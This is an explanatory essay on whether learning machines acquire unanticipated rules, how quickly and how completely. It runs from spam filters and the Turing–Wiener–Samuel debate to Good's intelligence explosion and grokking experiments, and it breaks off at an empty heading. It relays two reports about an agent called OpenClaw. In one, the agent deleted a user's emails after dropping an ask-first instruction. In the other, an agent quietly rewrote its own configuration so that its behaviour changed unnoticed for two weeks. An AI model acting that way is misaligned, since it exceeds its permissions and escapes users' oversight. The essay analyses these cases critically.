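# Machines that infer their own rules: whether they learn unanticipated things, how quickly, and how completely

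## How a machine comes to follow rules nobody wrote

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program's behaviour comes from examples or rewards rather than from instructions written by a programmer. It underlies spam filters, machine translation, programs that play Go, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In all of these, people write the learning procedure and choose the data, and the procedure determines the rules that the finished system follows. For the larger systems, nobody can list those rules.

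People have worried about machines following rules nobody wrote for almost as long as learning programs have existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and act on them faster than the programmers could follow. This worry involves three questions that are easily confused: what a system can learn beyond what its makers had in mind, how quickly it learns it, and how completely. A spam filter illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss them.

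### Two ways to build a spam filter

The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described trying both, starting with rules he wrote himself. A single rule, which flagged any message containing the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of innocent mail. He kept writing rules for about six months, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they wrongly flagged more innocent mail.

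Then Graham let a program find the signs of spam. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The program counted how often each word occurred in each group and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing that word was spam. To judge a new message, it combined the probabilities for the fifteen most telling words. This filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. One of its best signs was "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page. Graham had not thought of it, but it indicated spam as well as any pornographic term did.

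Those are one man's figures for his own mailbox. A fairer comparison tests both kinds of filter on the same mail. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, did this in 2000 with 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. The keyword patterns that came with Microsoft's Outlook 2000 caught 53% of the spam, and 88% of the messages they flagged were spam. A learned filter much like Graham's caught 82%, and 99% of the messages it flagged were spam. The legitimate messages all came from one mailing list for linguists, which probably made the learned filter's job easier than it would be in an ordinary inbox. The result also depends on how bad it is to lose a legitimate message. When that was counted as 999 times as bad as letting a spam through, even the learned filter was better than no filter at only one of the settings tested.

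### One correction, worked through

These filters learn by counting, but most current systems learn by correcting errors, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example with film reviews in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, and the same numbers would also work for mail.

Suppose a filter looks at two things only: how many times "free" occurs in a message (x₁) and how many times "meeting" does (x₂). It has three adjustable numbers, a weight for each word (w₁ and w₂) and a constant b, and all three start at zero. For each message it computes

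z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and turns z into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then it looks at the label, y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and moves each weight by the rule

new w = old w − 0.1 × (p − y) × x

where 0.1 is the learning rate, the size of the step. The constant b follows the same rule with x set to 1.

The first message is spam and contains "free" three times and "meeting" twice. The weights and b start at zero, so z is 0, p is 0.5, and the error, p − y, is −0.5. The weight on "free" rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, the weight on "meeting" by 0.10, and b by 0.05. If the filter processed the same message again, it would now give a 0.67 chance of spam. But it also now counts "meeting" as a sign of spam, merely because the word happened to be in this message.

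The second message is legitimate and contains "meeting" three times but not "free". The filter gives it a 0.59 chance of being spam, which is wrong, and the correction lowers the weight on "meeting" by about 0.18. The weight on "free" doesn't change because the word was absent.

| | Weight on "free" | Weight on "meeting" | Constant b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the spam message | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
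| After the legitimate message | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

After two messages, the filter follows a rule that counts "free" towards spam and "meeting" against it. A person chose the two words and the update formula, but nobody wrote the rule.

The adjustable numbers in this example are the model's parameters, which store whatever it has learned. Training is the repeated adjustment of these parameters. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, and one correction reduced it from 0.69 to 0.40 for the spam message.

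Generalisation means getting cases right that were not in the training data, so it has to be measured on separate cases. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained a filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the new junk, and 97.1% of what it flagged was junk. (Junk made up 88% of their whole collection, so even a filter that flagged everything would have scored fairly well on the second figure.) When they added about 55 hand-picked features, such as the phrase "only $" or the type of address the sender used, the two figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. Human knowledge of junk mail therefore still helped a good deal, though the program calculated how much each feature should count.

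### From a filter to a language model

Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as many such classifiers stacked in layers, each layer taking the outputs of the one below as its inputs. People no longer have to choose the features, because training finds the intermediate features as well as the final rule. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

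In the two-word filter, the loss has a single lowest point, and small corrections lead there from any start. With several layers, that is no longer guaranteed. Training can settle in different places depending on the random numbers it began with, which researchers call the seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed can end up with different rules.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Like the filter, it sorts its input into categories, but it has one category for every word in the vocabulary instead of two. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. No one has to label the examples, because the text already contains the next word. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this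 stage by its usual name, pre-training. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Two further kinds of training usually follow. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good outputs. The reward may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning leaves even more to the training process than learning from examples does, because developers reward success without showing the model what a good answer looks like.

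### Four senses of "unanticipated"

People who call something a system learned "unanticipated" may mean that the designers never specified it, that nobody predicted it, that nobody noticed it once it was there, or that nobody wanted it. Arguments about the fear of unanticipated learning often switch between these meanings, even though something can fit one and not another.

Graham never specified "ff0000" as a sign of spam, but his filter caught spam as he wanted, and he found the odd sign as soon as he looked at the results. Nearly everything in a neural network is unanticipated in the sense that nobody specified it. CSET points out in an explainer on emergence that nobody programs a language model with the fact that apples grow on trees, or that the verb "bring" needs an object. People design only the network's simple structure and the training procedure. Every language model, dangerous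 or harmless, therefore does things its makers never specified, so that fact alone is a poor reason for alarm.

Researchers have made forecasts that can be compared with what happened, and some were wrong. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, has run competitions to forecast how well language models would do at particular tasks. According to CSET, the forecasts made in 2021 for the following year were dramatically too low. Yet the tasks were chosen beforehand, people were watching the scores, and developers were trying to raise them. Forecasts made a year later for 2023 came much closer, so forecasts are not always so far off. The dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly in larger models, is also about prediction.

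A trained model can also have abilities that nobody knows about. Some time after developers had trained their models, researchers found that asking a model to "think step by step" made it much better at mathematical problems. The parameters had not changed, so the model already had the capability, if capability means what a system can do under some conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools or further training that bring out such capabilities.

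Unwanted conduct need not involve anything newly learned. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools), began deleting a user's emails. The user could see what was happening but could not stop it remotely. The user had told the agent to ask before acting, but its working memory had filled up, and the step that condenses it had discarded that instruction. The agent had lost a restriction on something mail agents can ordinarily do.

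The old fear is of something unpredicted and unwanted that goes unnoticed for long enough to matter. A second OpenClaw report in Sheth and colleagues comes closer to that. An agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people didn't notice the change in its behaviour until two weeks later. Both reports are second-hand. In both, the trouble arose in the software and text around the model, and there was no sign that the model's parameters had changed.

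### What would count as an answer

To show what a machine has learned, researchers have to name an ability or rule and give a test that the system passes and that a system without it would fail. A positive result can be solid, but a negative one is always provisional because, as CSET stresses, tests can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. For example, any test of mathematical skill run before the discovery of step-by-step prompting understated what the models could do.

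"How quickly" has two meanings. One is the speed of learning within a single training run, which researchers measure by the number of training steps or examples between a network failing a test and passing it. The other is the speed of progress between models, measured by the change in scores from one model to its successors over months or years. You can't infer much about one speed from the other. A network could acquire an ability in the last hour of its training and still belong to a line of models that hardly improves from year to year. The forecasters of 2021 misjudged progress between models, and were not asked about learning within a single run.

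For the fear, either speed matters only in comparison with how fast people can check. That can be slow. After OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, it took almost a year for researchers to design and carry out a trial of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. (They did not seem to.)

Completeness is the share of the cases a rule ought to cover that the system gets right, including cases unlike those it trained on. A system can score high on familiar cases even if its rule is too narrow. One of the few spams to get past Graham's filter did so because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "tcl", the names of programming languages. Such words were common in his legitimate mail but not in his spam, so the filter had learned to treat them as strong evidence that a message was legitimate. That rule suited Graham's old mail very well but is a bad one for mail in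 general. Measuring how completely a system has learned something therefore takes at least two tests, one on cases like the training data and another on cases chosen to be different.

### Systems that go on producing surprises

Researchers call a system open-ended if it never stops surprising its makers, which is a stronger condition than surprising them once or even a hundred times. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea formally.

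A system produces a sequence of things, which they call artifacts: designs, scientific papers, ways of playing a game. An observer watches and keeps a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss when it has seen the artifacts up to time t and predicts the one at a later time T, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

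In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that having seen more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system is both.

Novelty and learnability are both needed to rule out noise. Random static on a television is learnable, because an observer can gradually work out the distribution of the dots, but after that it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary new distributions, the novelty may continue, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one. A productive research laboratory could meet both conditions for a student in the same field. Its later papers are more and more surprising to someone who stopped reading early, and reading the earlier ones helps with each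 new one. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players because, as training went on, it kept finding play that beat even people who had studied its earlier play.

An ordinary trained model does not necessarily qualify. It learns from a fixed set of data. Unlike static, that data must have a learnable pattern, or the model could not have learned it, so an observer able to model the same data will eventually have nothing left to find out. In the simplest case, the two-word spam filter, anyone who reads its three numbers can predict everything it will do.

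The argument is weaker than it sounds for a large language model, because no person can model a training set drawn from across the internet. Hughes and colleagues allow that such a model may look open-ended to people over a broad enough range of subjects, because people would reach the limits of their memory before the model ran out of novelty. Whether a system is open-ended always depends on the observer. A Go program would never show anything new to an oracle that knew perfect play, and an average player would at some point stop learning from it. Open-endedness also does not imply completeness, because a system can keep producing new things forever and still leave parts of its subject untouched.

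They also concede that developers sometimes retrain models on new data, and that a model's output depends on its input text, which could in principle keep supplying new material. Agents use their input this way more than chatbots did in 2024. Sheth and colleagues place current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. Models with a lasting memory, and agents that rewrite their own instructions as OpenClaw did, fall in between.

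## The argument before the evidence: Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea that a machine cannot go beyond what people put into it is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. More than a century later, people were still using versions of her remark to calm fears about learning machines. Hardly any such machines existed by then, so people on both sides of the dispute relied mostly on argument rather than evidence.

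### Surprise and consequences

Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), noted that Lovelace had claimed less than people later attributed to her. Her sentence does not contain the word "only", and the only evidence she had was one unbuilt machine. Turing agreed with Douglas Hartree, who had written in 1949 that her remark left open whether someone could build a machine that learns. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated such a machine.

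Turing then considered a bolder version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him. For example, he would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that he had assumed it, and be startled by the result. He admitted that his own hurried calculations were at fault, and he expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises.

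Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a thermometer can surprise anyone who guesses the temperature wrongly. But if the worry is that machines will do things their makers did not anticipate, it hardly matters whether the surprise comes from the machine's originality or from the maker's failure to work out what it would do, because the maker is unprepared in both cases.

Turing's better reply was that the objection rests on a false assumption, that people who know a fact also know all its consequences. Someone who wrote every line of a program can easily think they know what it will do. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. Turing himself knew the rule and could presumably have worked out any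 answer by hand, but not in two seconds, so knowing the rule wouldn't have let him predict a reply before the machine gave it.

### A pupil its teacher cannot see into

Turing also had a practical reason to want machines that learn. He thought a machine might need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so the job would take sixty people fifty years. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and educating it. Part of the education would be rewards, which make whatever the machine has just done more likely to happen again, and punishments, which make it less likely. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

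Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This differs greatly from Lovelace's picture of a machine carrying out orders. It also raises the question of how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. Turing answered that the basic rules stay fixed while lesser ones change, and he compared this to the United States Constitution. Likewise, the two-word spam filter's update formula stays fixed while its weights change.

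Turing did not expect this kind of learning to be fast or perfect. A teacher who uses only rewards and punishments cannot convey more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would receive many blows before learning it. He also argued that learned skills are never completely certain, since otherwise the learner could not unlearn them.

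Turing did leave open the possibility that one idea could set off many more in a machine, as a neutron can set off a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one in reply. A few are supercritical, and a single idea can lead them to a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He did not answer the question, and he said that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

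### Wiener: criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected outright the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He objected even more to the comfort people took from it, that a machine made by people must always remain open to their interference. His argument has four steps:

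1. Learning machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, so the designers will not foresee everything the machines do.
2. People may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but they may need more time than the machine needs to act.
3. Machines work much faster than people, so understanding may arrive only after the machine has finished its task.
4. Criticism is useless by then. To ward off disaster, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

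The second step is sound because it follows from Turing's point about consequences and doesn't require the machine to have a will of its own.

The third is weaker because a machine that calculates fast doesn't necessarily cause harm fast. A checkers program may examine a great many positions in thirty seconds, but then it makes one move and waits. Wiener's warning applies to actions that are "fast and irrevocable", and he was thinking of machines that might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Yet in one of his best examples, the harm is slow. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output ruins its owner, who could have stopped production but finds out six months too late that it was necessary. Wiener likened this lack of timely information to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because no information comes back from the legs.

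The argument also doesn't explain why the machine would do anything bad in the meantime. Wiener explained this with stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that a machine trained on war games might learn to win on points and sacrifice national survival if the scoring did not match what the country wanted. The disaster he described therefore requires a badly stated goal and a strategy nobody foresaw, as well as too little time to step in.

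His evidence was much tamer, since the learning machines he could point to played board games. The chess machines were fair amateurs. The checkers machines, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, were clearly better than the person who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that learning machines "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control. That goes too far, because the programmer could still stop, reset or rewrite the machine whenever he liked, even though he could no longer foresee its moves well enough to beat it.

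In 1960, in the best-known statement of the fear, Wiener also described what the programs did badly. They were clumsy in the endgame because they followed the same strategy throughout, although a nearly empty board calls for manoeuvring rather than attack. Friends of his expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to predict. He thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

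### What the checkers program was given

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, slightly less than Wiener's figure, it learned to play better than he did.

The program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, and picked its own move accordingly. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, much like the sum in the spam filter. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book with a preface from 1963, used three features to explain how learning changes the play: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose their weights are 9, 4 and 4, and learning changes them to 10, 3 and 2. With invented feature values for two possible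 moves, the effect looks like this:

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with 9, 4, 4 | Score with 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 2 | −1 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| Move B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 16 |

Before learning, the program plays B. Afterwards, in the same position, it plays A.

Samuel's program learned its weights by playing. In one of his two methods, it compared the score it had given a position with a score it calculated later in the game by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, so it raised the weights of the features that had counted in the position's favour. If the later score was lower, it reduced those weights. No one told the program which moves were good. It could also play against a copy of itself, which received the new weights whenever the learning version won.

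Samuel gave the program the rules of checkers and a list of 38 features. The program used 16 features at a time and replaced those that proved least useful. In one early series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost first place and later regained it with the opposite sign, so the program now scored as a drawback something it had previously scored as an advantage.

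Samuel fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, so the program could not change it through learning. He wrote that if he reversed the rule's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and practice would only make it better at that.

Eight years later the program was stronger but still uneven. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described this kind of learning as surprisingly good in the middle game and poor in the opening and endgame. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games against the program by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Samuel had also made no progress in getting the program to invent its own features. People still wrote the list of features, and the experts he consulted could not put most of what they knew into words.

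### Samuel's reply, and what "put in" means

Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from his work, and published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, barring occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

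Samuel claimed that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. This is true if "put in" covers everything that causes the output, including the program, the starting weights and every move of every game played. But it is then equally true of any working machine, however dangerous. The claim is reassuring only if "put in" means that the programmer knew about the thing or chose it, and in that sense it is false of Samuel's own program. His 1959 paper described the correct signs and weights as unknown and unspecified. Wiener also observed that a learning program absorbs part of its style of play from its opponents.

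Replying in *God and Golem*, Wiener accepted that "in one sense" the designer had built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer had foreseen all its new habits. He argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he would have had no trouble beating the program, yet for a time it beat him rather consistently. His conclusion doesn't follow, because the designer of a pocket calculator knows exactly how it works but still can't do long division as fast. The program's shifting weights are better evidence that it had habits Samuel did not foresee.

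(The two men's accounts of the rivalry differ. Wiener wrote that Samuel, who was no expert, learned to win again after some instruction and practice. A magazine article from 1964, based partly on Samuel's views, had the machine still beating him consistently. They may have been describing different versions.)

Much of Samuel's reply still holds. The program could not change its aim of winning at checkers and showed no sign of having any other. Its new rules were all weightings of features that a person had written down, so what it learned could be unanticipated only within narrow limits. Wiener was also wrong to treat losing a game as a loss of control.

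But Samuel's point about intentions is less comforting than he made it sound. In give-away checkers, every subsidiary intention follows faithfully from what the programmer specified. If he had got the sign wrong by mistake, the program would have become steadily better at the wrong thing. This is very close to what Wiener feared when he told stories of a genie that obeys people's requests literally.

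When Samuel offers a choice between magic and a mechanical human will, he also leaves out the ordinary possibility that a programmer doesn't know everything that follows from a program. Wiener's argument requires only that possibility.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reports Samuel's view that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to take a greater amount of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine will have. This was the assumption that mattered most to him in his later interviews, and it implied that people would stay ahead of machines, since any advance in the machine would require a greater advance in them. Turing's child machine was a proposal to do without that understanding. Samuel's own program is also evidence against his view, because he was a weak checkers player and the program played better than he did. He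 needed to understand how to make a program learn, but not to understand checkers as well as the program would.

Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. Researchers were already building crude artificial networks whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, but he guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. His 1959 paper had described such networks as the route to general-purpose learning machines. He thought they were far from practical, and had chosen to design a program that could learn only certain specific things. Today's language models come from the approach he set aside, though they are not copies of the brain, and training finds their features as well as their weights. The limits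 that kept his checkers program predictable do not apply to them in the same way.

### What Samuel thought afterwards

Samuel kept to his view of the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an earlier, more hopeful paper by Wiener about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed and accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

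In the early 1950s, Wiener was calm because he believed computers would always be far simpler than the brain. Samuel also conceded in his comments that computers had since become much more complex, faster and cheaper, and were doing best in information processing, the field Wiener had thought beyond them. In a draft, Samuel remarked that these developments would have made Wiener's obsession much worse.

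Samuel's verdict seems fair for the years up to 1981. It doesn't much weaken Wiener's argument, which was about what would happen as machines became more capable. Few machines of that period learned anything at all, let alone acted on it too fast for anyone to check.

Burck had weighed the fear in much the same way. The computer could learn "after a fashion", he wrote, and show purpose if one defined purpose narrowly. Two researchers, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, had warned that military computers might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make a judgement. Burck took the point seriously but objected that such warnings came from supposition and extrapolation, not experience. He was right, but the optimists were extrapolating too, including Samuel in his assurance that people would always stay on top. Herbert Simon, one of the leading researchers, had predicted in 1957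 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and with three years left he still stood by the prediction.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener worried about how fast machines act. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the period's strongest claim about how fast they might improve, though Turing had come close to it. Turing expected that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", in a 1951 passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

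Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

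The argument assumes that someone can build the first such machine, which Good had tried to make plausible a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them to develop the human form, so he reckoned that reaching the lizard's level would be most of the work. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

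Even if someone builds the first machine, a machine that can design a better one may not do so faster. If its successor takes two years to design and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, the design times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never reaches four years. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last, so that each machine takes one and a half times as long to design as the one before, ten generations take more than 220 years. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so both fit Good's stated premises, but only the first is an explosion. He needed a further premise, that designers improve faster than the design problem gets harder, and his short argument does not provide it. Building and testing the machines would add more time.

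Good was less certain in 1962 than the word "unquestionably" suggests. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. Machines would then be fantastically useful for finding information but uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. An editor's note with the essay added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

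Good also had an answer to Lovelace and Samuel. He wrote that the cliché that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do was becoming less convincing, now that programs played checkers and sometimes found better proofs in elementary geometry than their programmers would have. He suggested saying that a machine has made a "judgement" when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected learning by reward to produce such judgements. People would understand even less after an intelligence explosion, because machines would design the later machines. Good did not try to guess what principles they would use.

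Good thought the effect on people would depend on the machines' aims. He had already written in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 argument has a similar condition, which people often leave out when they quote it. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends by calling the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. The fuller text in Gizmodo adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

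## Experiments on small networks: how suddenly an ability forms

When Wiener and Good argued about how fast machines might learn, they could not watch an ability form. Researchers now do this by choosing one ability, training a network that starts without it, and testing the network repeatedly during training. Most of these experiments use small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

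### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables. The arithmetic was modular, so the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. On a seven-hour clock, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, and 10 wraps around to 3.

Their best-known run used a clock with 97 hours, which allows 9,312 different divisions. The network trained on half of them. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn about the numbers only from how they appeared together in the equations.

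The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have wrongly concluded that this network could only memorise.

In this run, the climb took up about nine tenths of the training. People usually describe grokking as sudden, but this run is better evidence that an ability can come late than that it can come fast.

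The delay depended heavily on how much data the network had. In a related task, where the training set was between 25% and 30% of all the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the network improved on the training equations and new ones more or less together. The network never learned some rules. For x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised the equations it was given, even when they made up 95% of the table.

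### The method inside

While a network's test scores stay flat, they don't show what it is doing internally. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed the internal workings of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition on a 113-hour clock from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle.

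A seven-hour clock, on which 5 + 4 = 2, is enough to show the method. Give each number an angle, at one seventh of a turn (51.4°) per unit. Then 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. To score a possible answer c, turn back by the angle of c and take the cosine of what remains:

score = cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle per unit.

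If c is right, the remaining angle is a whole number of full turns, so the cosine has its highest value, 1. The method then repeats this with a different angle per unit and adds the scores.

| Possible answer | One seventh of a turn per unit | Two sevenths of a turn per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

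The right answer already scores highest in the first column, and the second increases its lead. On a 113-hour clock, a single slow rotation would hardly separate neighbouring answers (the runner-up would score 0.998). The network used five different rotations. It stored the sine and cosine of each number's angle and combined them with the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

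Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five rotations greatly increased the loss. Deleting everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Nobody had put trigonometry into the program or the data.

A network can use a method like this even when its workings look disorderly. Networks that learned modular multiplication had seemed to use a much less orderly method than those that learned addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent disorder to the researchers' tools, which suited only addition. It shows that the network turns multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of the same base and adding the exponents. On the seven-hour clock, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Power and colleagues had pointed out this equivalence between the two operations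 in 2022, four years before anyone identified it in a network.

### What happened while the scores stayed flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they measured how much of it was present in copies of the network saved at each stage of training. One measure is the loss when only the five rotations are kept, which falls as the method becomes usable. The other is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed, which rises as the network comes to rely on the method instead of memory.

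The network memorised its training sums during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Its loss on both old and new sums then stayed flat until about pass 9,400, but both measures of its internal workings were changing as it shifted from memory to rotation. The test score jumped only in the last stage, between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

That last stage depended on weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every parameter towards zero. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table, so once the method worked, weight decay removed the table. The network's accuracy on new sums rose sharply during this removal, after it had already learned the general method.

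This is good evidence, but only for one network on one task. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or something similar to grok, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple case in which grokking happens without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

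The two measures also have a serious drawback as a warning system, because Nanda and colleagues had to know which five rotations the finished network would use in order to calculate them. They also conceded that they could not predict when the jump would come.

The long delay does not always occur when a network learns. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested arithmetic on clocks with 193, 197 and 199 hours, and no model size it sampled showed a delay with all ten random seeds. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a language model memorised different data at different times, with no single moment at which it went from memorising to generalising. For particular groups of data, scores on related tests rose sharply some time after the training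 loss had levelled off.

A hidden ability can also be complete enough to use. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small image generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. At first it drew something closer to one of the kinds it had trained on. Later in training, the researchers could get small blue circles by directly altering the network's internal activity, well before ordinary instructions worked. Testing with instructions alone would have dated the ability too late. These were toy pictures with two or three properties, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the result extends to large models.

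### A circuit in two steps

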